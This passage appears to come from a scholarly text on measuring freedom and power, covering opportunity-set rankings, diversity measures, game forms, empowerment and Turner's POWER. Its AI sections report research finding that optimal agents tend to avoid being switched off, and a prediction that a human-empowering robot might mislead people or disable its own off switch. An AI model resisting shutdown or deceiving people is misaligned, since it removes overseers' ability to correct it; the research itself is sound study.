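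This account faces a harder case if Jill is sure, and right, that she wants to be an engineer. Flexibility is then worth nothing to her, yet closing every other career to her would seem to take away some of her freedom. *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities* (Nehring and Puppe, 1999) distinguishes the flexibility reading from normative readings of the same formula. On a normative reading, the list could contain tastes that a reasonable person might have, whether or not Jill will have them. This restores the value of the other careers, but somebody then has to decide which tastes are reasonable.

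### How different the alternatives are

Those who want to leave preferences out have tried to measure variety directly. Klemisch-Ahlert treats alternatives as points in a space and ranks menus by the region they span, so a new alternative adds freedom only if it lies outside that region. Van Hees objects that someone who may express only the extreme opinions on a left–right scale would, on this measure, have as much freedom of speech as someone who may also express many opinions in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this because she thinks the extremes mainly determine freedom of speech.

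In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed sorting alternatives into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. The two cars would then count as one alternative. But this method has no degrees of similarity, so {blue train, red bus} would give as much freedom as {blue train, red wine}, as van Hees notes.

Van Hees tried to account for degrees of difference by changing the independence axiom. In his version, if two menus tie and the same alternative is added to both, the menu that was further from the new alternative ranks higher. If one menu already ranked higher and was at least as far from the new alternative as the other menu, it still ranks higher. This plausible version leads to a contradiction if the distance from a menu to an alternative is measured from the menu's nearest member.

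Take four holidays in Greece, lasting 1, 2, 3 and 4 weeks. By indifference, {1} ~ {4}.

1. Add 3 to both. It is two weeks away from 1 and one week away from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
2. Add 2 to both. It is one week away from the nearest member of each, so {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
3. Start again from {1} ~ {4} and add 2 before 3. By the same reasoning, {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}, and then {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

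The results of steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Van Hees proves a similar impossibility for the distance to the furthest member. He explains that both measures depend on only one member of the menu. The two-week holiday is one week shorter than the three-week holiday, which is in both {1, 3} and {3, 4}, but it falls between two available holidays only in {1, 3}.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, measure variety by attributes instead of distances. They had biodiversity in mind, and ask how Noah should have decided which animals to save. Each attribute has a weight, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has:

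v(A) = Σ λ(p), over all attributes p that some member of A has.

In the transport example, suppose being a train and being a car each have weight 4, each colour has weight 1, and the train is grey.

| Menu | Attributes | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| {train} | train, grey | 5 |
| {blue car} | car, blue | 5 |
| {red car} | car, red | 5 |
| {blue car, red car} | car, blue, red | 6 |
| {train, red car} | train, grey, car, red | 10 |
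| {train, blue car, red car} | train, grey, car, blue, red | 11 |

Each attribute counts once, no matter how many options have it. The second car therefore adds only its colour, while the train adds nearly all its attributes.

The measure also avoids the contradiction about holidays. Suppose the attributes are lasting at least 2, 3 or 4 weeks and lasting at most 1, 2 or 3 weeks, each with weight 1. Then {1, 3} has diversity 5 and {3, 4} has diversity 4. Adding the two-week holiday raises the diversity of {3, 4} to 5 but leaves that of {1, 3} unchanged, because each of its attributes is already shared by the one-week or three-week holiday. So {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} tie, as their symmetry suggests. Anyone who thinks intermediate holidays should add something can include an attribute for each exact length.

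Distances are still enough in some special cases. Nehring and Puppe (2003) show that if the attributes form a hierarchy, as in a classification of species, one can work out the diversity of any set step by step from the dissimilarities between pairs. The vehicles form such a hierarchy because each colour belongs to only one of them.

The diversity measure and Kreps's formula are closely related. On a dance night, the worst of Kamala's three films is worth −3 to her. We can treat being worth at least 0 as an attribute with weight 3, and being worth at least 5 as an attribute with weight 5. The value of the best film in any menu is then −3 plus the weights of the attributes found in that menu. For {y, z}, this is −3 + 3 = 0, and for {w}, it is −3 + 3 + 5 = 5. If we do the same for each taste, Kreps's formula becomes a diversity measure plus a constant. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom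 of Choice in a Savage Framework* develops this connection into a theory of freedom based on attributes. Counting alternatives is another special case of the diversity measure, in which each alternative has its own single attribute and all attributes have equal weight.

The formula is general enough that {train, red car} can rank far above {blue car, red car} or only just above it, depending on the weights. It therefore makes judgments about variety consistent, but the judgments themselves must come from elsewhere. Van Hees also notes Ian Carter's view that the variety of a person's options should not count separately at all.

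### When others affect the outcome

All these rankings assume that the agent gets whatever she picks. Written as a table, a menu has only one column, so there is no difference between an option and its outcome. A menu therefore cannot represent a neighbour who can lock a gate. Ryan (2012), in slides on freedom rankings, takes the set of alternatives as given and acknowledges that this leaves out "negative freedoms".

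The assumption is important because enlarging a menu can be bad for someone who doesn't get to pick from it. Foster imagines that Jill chooses a menu but someone or something else chooses from it. If the choice is random, adding a below-average alternative lowers the value she can expect. If a mortal enemy chooses, he will pick the worst alternative, so an addition can never help her and may hurt her. Both cases violate even the weakened forms of the axioms, which require a larger menu to be always at least as good.

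*Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, covers rankings of sets both as opportunities and as the possible results of an uncertain choice. In a table whose rows are the agent's choices and whose columns are the environment's states, the agent can choose between outcomes in the same column, while the environment settles which outcome in a row she gets. Somebody who saw only the outcomes might not be able to tell whether the agent or the environment had settled them. Rommeswinkel (2020), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, compares a player who gets an apple or a banana by an even lottery with one who is equally likely to choose either, and argues that the two situations need not be equally good.

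In a table with several rows and several columns, one can count the agent's distinct options, the outcomes that might occur, or the outcomes she can ensure individually. For a menu, all three counts are the same.

| Agent | Distinct options | Possible outcomes | Outcomes she can ensure individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| menu {x, y} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| handshake table | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| single cell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
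| one option, a coin decides between x and y | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Counting possible outcomes is the least plausible measure, because it gives the agent in the last row a score of two even though she has no choice. Counting ensurable outcomes is a version of guaranteed power, and like the other versions it ranks the handshake table equal to the single cell. Only counting distinct options ranks the handshake table above the single cell and the single cell equal to the coin.

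This number measures only richness of options. A commitment that removes a distinct option always lowers the number, so it agrees with the relation "richer in options" wherever that relation ranks two agents, and it ranks all the other pairs too. But it gives the handshake agent the same score as somebody who can choose between x and y. It also treats all agents with a single option as equals, including one who is sure of x and one who might end up with any of a hundred outcomes. Pattanaik and Xu's reason for the indifference axiom still applies, since neither agent has a choice, but the two agents clearly differ in how much the environment can affect their outcomes.

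Several economists have therefore tried to measure freedom in game forms, such as the handshake table, instead of in menus. Bervoets (2007) compares game forms in *Freedom of choice in a social context*. Ahlert (2010), who had earlier published as Klemisch-Ahlert, reduces a game form to two sets for each person in *A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms*: the outcomes she can actively determine and those she can actively exclude. Ahlert then applies the methods for ranking menus to these sets.

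In the handshake table, the agent can determine x and exclude y by holding back. The comparison with the single cell depends on what "actively" means. If it means that the agent could also have left the matter open, the single-cell agent determines and excludes nothing, and the handshake agent has more freedom. If it means only that the result is certain, both agents determine x, and it is doubtful whether excluding y should count in the single cell, where y can't occur at all. On either reading, the handshake agent gets no credit for being able to try for y, because whether y results depends on the other party.

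Braham's *Freedom, Power, and Success* measures something more specific, a person's freedom to perform one particular action. He takes up Keith Dowding and van Hees's discussion of a "freedom function" that gives such a freedom a value between 0 and 1. In the handshake table, one natural value for the freedom to shake hands is the probability p that the other party reaches out.

The same probability is what Kreps's formula needs once the outcome depends on somebody else. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want x or y, finds out which before she acts, and values the outcome she wants at 1 and the other at 0. In the single cell, she gets what she wants half the time, so her position is worth ½. If she could choose freely between x and y, it would be worth 1. In the handshake table, she is sure of x when she wants it and gets y with probability p when she wants that, so her position is worth

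½ · 1 + ½ · p = ½ + p/2.

If the other party never reaches out, her second option is worth nothing, so she is no better off than in the single cell. If he always reaches out, the handshake table is as good as the menu {x, y}. But the table has two distinct options whatever the value of p.

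## The view that power is average influence over outcomes

A measure must assign a probability to each column of the table to show how much the handshake agent's second option helps her. With these probabilities, an option that others usually block still counts, but only a little.

AI researchers have developed two main measures of this kind. *Empowerment* is how much information an agent's actions can carry to her later observations. POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word) is how well she could do on average across many goals.

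### Actions as signals

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) base their measure on communication theory, in which a sender chooses a signal, a noisy channel may distort it, and a receiver sees the result. The channel's *capacity* is the most information, in bits, that the result can carry about the signal. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the signal and the later state of her sensors as the result, and define her empowerment as the capacity of this channel.

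In a table, let p(a) be how often the agent takes option a, and let p(w | a) be the chance that option a leads to outcome w. The overall chance of w is then p(w) = Σₐ p(a) p(w | a). If she observes the outcome,

Empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(w | a) log₂[p(w | a) / p(w)],

where the sum runs over all options and outcomes.

The ratio p(w | a) / p(w) is the factor by which the probability of w changes once we know that she took a. If her choice makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If her choice makes w twice as likely, the logarithm is 1, or one bit. The sum averages these logarithms, weighting each by p(a) p(w | a), the probability that a and w occur together. Empowerment concerns what she could do, so we take the maximum, using the mixture of options that carries the most information, whether or not she would ever choose it.

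Suppose the other party in the handshake table reaches out half the time. Holding back always gives x, and reaching out gives x or y with equal chances. An observer who sees y knows that the agent reached out, but one who sees x can't be sure what she did. The best mixture is to reach out two times in five, which gives y a chance of 1/5 and x a chance of 4/5.

| Option and outcome | Chance | Logarithm of the ratio |
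|---|---|---|
| hold back, x | 3/5 | log₂(5/4) |
| reach out, x | 1/5 | log₂(5/8) |
| reach out, y | 1/5 | log₂(5/2) |

The last two logarithms add up to log₂(25/16), which is twice log₂(5/4). The total is therefore (3/5 + 2/5) log₂(5/4) = log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits. The agent of the single cell has an empowerment of 0, and someone who can choose freely between x and y has an empowerment of 1 bit.

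### A box that moves

In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), the same researchers computed empowerment in simple simulated worlds. In one, an agent on an infinite grid could stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring cells, and it could sense its own position. The moves involved no randomness, so empowerment was the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could reach. In n steps it could reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. For five steps that is 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits.

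The researchers then put a box on the grid. When the agent couldn't move the box, its five-step empowerment fell to as little as 5.86 bits near the box, because the box put a few cells out of reach. When the agent could push the box, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because it could now produce about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's, though it could reach no more cells than before. If it could push the box but not sense it, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box.

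The researchers had not told the program whether boxes were useful or a nuisance. They summed up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." In worlds like these, without chance or other agents, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results the agent's actions can produce. The paper suggests how interference could affect empowerment. If a predator eats the agent, all the agent's later actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero.

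### The best average over many goals

Empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start instead from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. For a state s,

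POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. V*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best policy for R would collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as one now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't do anything about it, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

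Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can settle in either of two states, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that can stay in one state or hop to a second state from which it must come straight back. As γ approaches 1, its POWER approaches 7/12, because it can have the first state's reward all the time but the second state's only half the time.

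The handshake agent is in a similar position. For a single choice, the corresponding measure is

average attainable value = E[max over a of Σₑ q(e) u(a·e)],

where q(e) is the probability of column e and u is a randomly drawn assignment of values to outcomes. This is close to Kreps's formula for flexibility, with goals in place of future tastes. If the other party reaches out half the time, holding back is worth u(x) and reaching out is worth ½u(x) + ½u(y). Reaching out is better only if u(y) is higher, and it then gains half the difference. Two such draws differ by 1/3 on average, and u(y) is the higher one half the time, so the average gain is ½ · ½ · 1/3 = 1/12. The agent's average attainable value is therefore 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12, against 1/2 for the single cell.

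A worst-case version replaces the average over columns with the lowest value in the row. Holding back is worth u(x) and reaching out is worth the lower of u(x) and u(y), so reaching out is never better. The result is 1/2, the same as for the single cell. It is also 1/2 if the other party moves first and chooses the column that is worst for her goal, since he can force x by holding back.

| Agent | Empowerment in bits | Average attainable value | Worst-case value |
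|---|---|---|---|
| single cell | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| handshake, other reaches out 1 time in 10 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| handshake, other reaches out half the time | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| handshake, other reaches out 9 times in 10 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| free choice of x or y | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both averages therefore rank the handshake agent above the single cell and below someone with a free choice. A count of options also ranks the handshake agent above the single cell, but not below someone with a free choice. The worst-case value matches the view that power is what an agent can guarantee.

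### Why most goals favour more options

Turner and colleagues used these definitions to examine the claim that highly capable artificial agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals were. In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to a final state z and the right path leads to a choice between x and y. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the three states. Going left is best in two of these and going right in four.

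The proof of the general result depends on swapping rewards. If left is strictly better under some reward function, z has a higher reward than both x and y. Swapping the rewards of z and x then makes right strictly better. This swap pairs each reward function that favours left with a distinct one that favours right, so among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to states, at least as many favour right as favour left.

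Their main theorem extends this to long-run patterns of behaviour, such as settling in a state or going round a cycle. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, policies that maximise average reward over the long run tend to end up in the larger set. As at the fork, "tend to" means that at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, while one still running can usually settle in many others. For most reward functions, it is therefore optimal to avoid being switched off.

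The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can fully observe and a policy that is exactly optimal. The copy must also be exact, and neither set may share states with the remaining patterns. Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They also point out that counting all reassignments equally provides little information about which rewards a designer would choose, since designers try to choose good ones.

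The action with more POWER is not always the best one. In one example, an action that leads to a state with more options has a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3. The alternative has a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3, so it is the better choice for most goals.

Assuming exact optimality also makes POWER overstate ability. Some policy has the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win. The same problem arises with Kenny's card player, since one of the cards she could draw is red. Turner and colleagues solve it by replacing the best policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, which has five possible final states and rewards drawn as before, the agent's POWER is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it has learned how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five. Turner's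 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that differences in POWER under optimal policies also hold under policies that are close enough to optimal.

### When the other players have goals too

A Markov decision process treats everyone except the agent as part of the environment. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021), a project that Turner supervised, extends POWER to games in which each player has a randomly drawn goal. To calculate a player's POWER, we hold the other players' strategies fixed, find the best result she could expect for each of her possible goals, and average these results.

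Turner first tried a definition in which everyone else works as effectively as possible against whatever goal the player has, but he dropped it because it "wasn't quite right". In the handshake table, that definition gives the worst-case value of 1/2. Holding the others' strategies fixed instead gives 7/12 if the other party reaches out half the time.

The main result concerns *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c. Stavrianos proves that

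POWER₁ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c,

with equality exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. The reason is that each player's POWER is at least the reward she actually expects, and exactly that if she is already playing as well as possible. The expected rewards add up to c, so any excess comes from players who could be doing better.

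In matching pennies, the players' total POWER depends on their strategies. Suppose one player gets 1 for a match, the other gets 1 for a mismatch, and both always show heads. The first player already gets 1, and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2, although they can't both win. If both toss their coins instead, neither can do better than an even chance of winning, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1.

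Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as players improve, because each loses the chance to exploit the others' mistakes. One commenter found this obvious, since one player's success in such games always leaves less for the rest. Turner answered that he had expected the players' total power to stay constant whatever they did, but the theorem shows that it doesn't.

The theorem doesn't cover the handshake when both parties want it, because their interests aren't opposed. Stavrianos suspected that POWER isn't scarce when all the players want the same thing. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats shared and opposed interests as the two extremes of a more general relationship, but offers that relationship only as a hypothesis.

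### Which probabilities, how long, and which goals

All these figures depend on the probabilities of the columns, and another person's choices don't come with fixed probabilities. If the other player in matching pennies shows heads half the time, both of the agent's options give even odds of either outcome. Her empowerment is zero and her average attainable value is 1/2, the same as for someone who has no choice. If he shows heads nine times in ten, the same options give her 0.53 bits of empowerment and an average attainable value of 0.63.

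One reply is to use the probabilities that reasonable players would produce, which is why Stavrianos pays special attention to equilibria. This works for matching pennies, where tossing the coins is the only equilibrium, but the handshake has more than one. Suppose each party has independently drawn values for x and y, and each reaches out only when they prefer y. Each then reaches out half the time, neither can do better by changing, and each has an average attainable value of 7/12. It is also an equilibrium for both parties never to reach out, since reaching out alone achieves nothing, and each then has an average attainable value of 1/2. To choose between these figures, we have to know how the two people behave.

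The measures also depend on the time horizon. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of the number of steps, and they give an example in which it never converges because its value depends on whether that number is odd or even. They also describe two worlds with the same empowerment at every horizon, although the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently in only one of them. POWER ranks that world higher for most distributions of goals. POWER also requires choosing a discount rate, γ, but this is less of a problem because Turner and colleagues prove that a small change in γ changes POWER only slightly. They accept that measuring information about the agent's whole path could fix empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted in 2005 that a sequence of sensor readings could replace the final one.

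A third choice is which results count as different, as with holding the umbrella in the left or right hand. Klyubin and colleagues let this depend on what the agent perceives, which can change the figures a great deal. If the outcomes in the handshake table include whether the agent offered her hand, she can always tell from the outcome which option she took. Her empowerment then rises from 0.32 bits to 1 bit, even if the other party never reaches out.

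POWER also requires a distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution ranks x above y, the handshake agent does no better than the agent of the single cell. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable distribution can give maximal POWER even to a state the agent can never leave. They again reply by counting reassignments. For most versions of any distribution, a state with more options has more POWER. This supports general claims about having more options, but it doesn't give the right figure for a particular person with particular aims.

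Turner later added a warning about artificial agents to his own copy of Stavrianos's post. He had come to think it was a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of a system trained with it, because rewards adjust the system during training and don't necessarily become its goal. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it weakens the inference from reward functions to the goals trained systems will have.

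### Influence in both directions

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures the environment's influence on the agent. It defines an agent's *plasticity* as the amount of information that its observations carry to its later actions. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it observes has no plasticity.

When agent and environment keep responding to each other, ordinary mutual information includes influence in both directions. Abel and colleagues separate the two with *directed information*, a measure from the 1990s. For actions A₁, …, Aₙ and observations O₁, …, Oₙ, it is

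I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations provide. Abel and colleagues extend the measure to any intervals of time, so one can measure how last week's observations affect today's actions.

Their first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. This follows from the symmetry of the definitions, because what the agent observes is what the environment does. In poker, having more chips gives Alice more possible bets, which makes her more empowered and gives Bob more to respond to.

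The second result is a limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period. The length of the period and the numbers of possible actions and observations set this limit. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not affect it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light except what it decided itself. In the rooms between, the mouse can partly control the light and also learn something from it. The limit applies to an agent's actual behavior, whereas the handshake agent's 0.32 bits are a maximum over everything she could do. If she always holds back, her actions carry no information.

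Plasticity is different from being interfered with, although the two might look alike. A neighbour who locks a gate after the traveller has set out changes what happens to her without changing what she does. When the agent looks out of the window, the weather influences whether she carries an umbrella, and she has more options as a result.

### Reliable power for people

Empowerment and average attainable value have a further blind spot. Someone who is certain of x and someone who gets x or y by the toss of a coin both have 0 bits and an average value of 1/2, although only the first can make plans. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that distinguishes them. They designed it for a robot whose aim is to increase the power of the people around it without guessing what they want. Each possible goal g is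 a set of states that the person might want to reach, and her power is

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ,

where V(g) is her chance of reaching g if she tries. They call this *ICCEA power*, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. Setting ζ above 1 makes several unreliable chances count for less than one reliable one.

With ζ = 2 and the goals {x} and {y}, a perfectly rational handshake agent always reaches x when x is her goal, and reaches y half the time when y is her goal. Her ICCEA power is log₂(1² + (½)²) = log₂(5/4), which happens to equal her empowerment. The two figures usually differ. If the other party reaches out nine times in ten, her ICCEA power is 0.86 bits and her empowerment is 0.76 bits.

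| Agent | Empowerment in bits | ICCEA power in bits, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| free choice of x or y | 1 | 1 |
| handshake, other reaches out half the time | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| single cell | 0 | 0 |
| one option, a coin decides between x and y | 0 | −1 |

The measure is still sensitive to how finely we describe the goals. If a handshake turns out firm or limp by chance, and we count each as a separate goal, the handshake agent's power falls to log₂(1 + 1/16 + 1/16), or 0.17 bits, while her empowerment stays the same. Heitzig and Potham advise against treating every state as a goal, partly because the results would change in undesirable ways as the robot's model of the world became more detailed.

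V(g) also accounts for people's mistakes. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible, but with too many options she is more likely to pick the wrong one. The number of options that gives her the most ICCEA power is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she picks the best option. For ζ = 2 and β = 3, that is 19 options.

When there are several people, the robot adds up their power in a way that protects those who have the least. With the recommended settings, no gain to a person who already has one bit of power can make up for taking away someone else's last choice between two options.

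Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the method can work with one person when the robot has an accurate model of her behaviour. They also predict that the robot might mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach more goals, or disable its own off switch if it estimated that it was useful enough. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

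The design still uses the worst case to predict what a person will do. The robot assumes she expects it to take whichever action is worst for her among those it hasn't ruled out. Suppose the robot is the other party in the handshake table, and she wants to shake hands. As long as the robot might hold back, she expects reaching out to do her no more good than holding back. If the robot commits to reaching out, she can shake hands whenever she likes, so a robot designed to increase her power has a reason to make that commitment.

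## What a promise by the environment changes

A robot that commits itself to reaching out removes a column from the other person's table, just as a promise does. She keeps all her guarantees, because an option that works against every column also works against the columns that remain. She may also gain new guarantees, but she can't gain a new distinct option.

Suppose a₀ and a₁ are duplicates, meaning that a₀·e = a₁·e for every e in E. A promise that keeps only the columns in a subset F of E leaves them duplicates, because the equation still holds for every e in F. Distinct options become duplicates if the promise deletes every column in which they differ. A promise can therefore lower an agent's number of distinct options but never raise it, even though it may add to what she can guarantee and never reduces it.

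### Two promises about a handshake

In the handshake table, if the other party promises to reach out, the agent gets x by holding back and y by reaching out. She then controls both {x} and {y}, since each of her options ensures one and prevents the other. If he promises not to reach out, both of her options give x, so they become duplicates. The table below compares her position before and after each promise, assuming that without a promise he reaches out half the time.

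| Measure | No promise | "I will reach out" | "I will not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes she can ensure individually | x | x, y | x |
| Controllable sets | none | {x}, {y} | none |
| Actual powers | {x}, {x, y} | {x}, {y} | {x} |
| Distinct options | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Empowerment in bits | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Average attainable value | 7/12 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Worst-case value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The promise to reach out improves every measure for her except her number of options, which stays at two. The promise not to reach out lowers her empowerment, her average value and her number of options, but leaves her guarantees the same. She is still no weaker under Garrabrant's strength relation, because deleting a column always gives a morphism from the old table to the new one.

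A promise in this sense can also be a threat. Suppose the neighbour from the earlier example swears to lock both of the traveller's gates. This leaves only the column in which she is stuck whichever road she takes. Before the threat, she could ensure only "by the hill or stuck", "by the valley or stuck" and the set of all three outcomes. Now she can also ensure {stuck}. Although she can no longer go anywhere, she has strictly more guarantees than before, so the strength relation ranks her strictly higher.

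A defender of guaranteed power could answer that only controllable sets should count. The traveller can't prevent being stuck, so her new guarantee gives her no control. This answer works for the traveller and also explains why the promise not to shake hands gives the handshake agent nothing. But Garrabrant's meteor example shows that control has a weakness too.

### Assuming that no meteor strikes

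In the meteor example, the agent controls nothing because a meteor strikes in a single column. If we assume that no meteor strikes, she again controls whether she carries an umbrella and whether her umbrella matches the weather.

The person who draws the table assumes that there will be no meteor, though nobody can promise this. What the agent controls depends on that assumption. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant mentions an alternative, describing what an agent does by her ensurable sets, which the meteor doesn't eliminate. He still emphasises controllable sets because they have other useful properties.

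Oddly, the agent also counts as able to observe whether the meteor strikes, although she never exists if it does. All her plans have the same outcome in the meteor column, so any of them meets the condition for observation there.

The meteor barely changes the other measures. The agent has four distinct options with or without the extra column. If the meteor strikes with probability ε, and rain and sun are otherwise equally likely, her empowerment is 1 − ε bits, because the outcome carries one bit of information about her choice unless the meteor strikes. A one-in-a-million chance of a meteor therefore reduces her empowerment by a millionth of a bit but removes all of her control.

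Control is so sensitive to remote possibilities that the concept is useful only once somebody has decided which columns to ignore. It is easy to ignore the columns in which a meteor strikes, and people do so whenever they say that someone controls what she carries. It is much harder to decide whether to ignore a column in which a neighbour who has a key uses it for the first time. Pettit and his critics disagree about columns of this kind.

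### One column left, and then none

Suppose the environment promises one particular move, so that only one column of the agent's table remains. The table is then a menu, and she gets whichever outcome she picks from it. If the column contains k different outcomes, she has k distinct options and can ensure any one of the k outcomes. Her empowerment is log₂ k bits. If each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, her average attainable value is k/(k + 1). All these figures rise with k, so the measures rank any two such agents the same way. Alpha-power and beta-power also become the same, because an option that works against the only remaining move works against every remaining move.

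Deleting the last remaining column leaves a table with no outcomes. The agent then trivially ensures and prevents every set, so she controls everything. She is also at least as strong as every other agent. Any function from another agent's options to hers gives a morphism, because her table has no columns in which the outcomes could disagree.

Someone could end up with this table by believing contradictory promises. Suppose the neighbour promises on Monday to lock the gate on Friday, then promises on Tuesday to leave it open on Friday. If the traveller deletes every column that breaks either promise, none are left. She can then prove both that she will arrive and that she will be stuck, because anything follows from a contradiction.

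The other measures don't make her all-powerful. Her options don't differ in any column, so they all count as one option. Empowerment and average attainable value are undefined, because both require probabilities that add up to 1 over the columns, and there are no columns. Pauly's condition that no group can force the empty set also rules this table out of coalition logic.

Requiring at least one column solves the formal problem, but the extreme case also shows how guarantees work in ordinary tables. An option guarantees a result when there is no column in which it fails. An agent can therefore gain a guarantee either by finding a better option or by facing fewer columns, and a list of her guarantees doesn't distinguish the two. Someone who only wants to be sure of a result can ignore the difference, but it matters for judging how much of the result is due to the agent, because the locked-in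 traveller's list includes guarantees that come from being stuck.

### A promise of rain and a view of the weather

Information can change a table differently from a promise, although people often describe a promise as a kind of information. When the student learned that her teacher was demanding, the effect on her table was the same as that of a promise. But looking out of the window added rows to the umbrella table, whereas a promise of rain would have deleted a column.

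Being able to find something out adds rows, and columns disappear once the agent finds it out. Before she looks out of the window, she has four options, including plans that depend on what she will see. If she looks and sees rain, the column for sun disappears, and "carry an umbrella" becomes a duplicate of "carry an umbrella only if it rains". She is left with the two options that a promise of rain would have given her.

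The table below compares the three umbrella agents. Rain and sun are assumed equally likely when both are possible, and the value of each outcome is drawn as before.

| Agent | Ensurable sets | Distinct options | Empowerment in bits | Average attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot see the weather | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| can see the weather | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| has a promise of rain | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

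Counting options ranks the view above the promise. The strength relation ranks the promise higher, because deleting the sun column from the four-row table gives the agent who has the promise. Average value ranks them equally, because the agent knows the weather and picks the better of two outcomes in both cases. Someone who hates rain would prefer the view, but average value is taken over people with every taste.

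The figure of 12 ensurable sets is inflated, because many of these sets differ only in whether they include outcomes with sun, which can no longer occur. If we remove those outcomes from W, only {ur}, {nr} and {ur, nr} remain. It is therefore safer to compare two agents by checking whether one can ensure every set the other can than by counting their ensurable sets.

The agent with the promise can also "ensure" rain, though she does nothing to bring it about, because it rains whichever option she takes. She can observe rain too, but only trivially. Every option counts as doing the right thing when it doesn't rain, because that never happens. Garrabrant proves that if an agent can both ensure and observe a property, every outcome in her table has it, as every outcome here has rain.

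For an agent who faces only chance, being able to see the column before choosing never lowers the average result. If column e has probability q(e), then

Σₑ q(e) · max over a of u(a·e) ≥ max over a of Σₑ q(e) u(a·e).

On the left, the agent picks the best option for each column separately, and she could always pick the same option for every column, as she has to on the right. The gain may be zero. Suppose the other party in the handshake tosses a coin to decide what to do and announces the result. The agent's average value is 2/3 for one result and 1/2 for the other, or 7/12 overall. This is the same as without the announcement, because she already does best by reaching out whenever she prefers y.

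### Knowledge as ability

In games with incomplete information, players don't know everything that affects the result. A player who will learn more has more strategies, because she can make her action depend on what she learns. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proves a converse. Suppose two normal-form games are the same except that some players have more strategies in one of them. Then there are two games with incomplete information that have these normal forms, and in which those players are better informed in the game where they have more strategies.

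A combination lock gives a rough idea of how more ability can amount to more knowledge. Anyone can turn the dials to any number, but only someone who knows the combination can reliably open the door. Telling her the combination gives her a new ability without changing the lock or her fingers. (The match isn't exact, since a stranger might guess correctly.)

Gossner's result means that we can't tell from the table alone whether an agent's extra row comes from a new skill or from knowing more when she acts. Either way, she is richer in options. Knowledge that she will get in time to use is different from a promise that some column will not occur.

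### When others know what she knows

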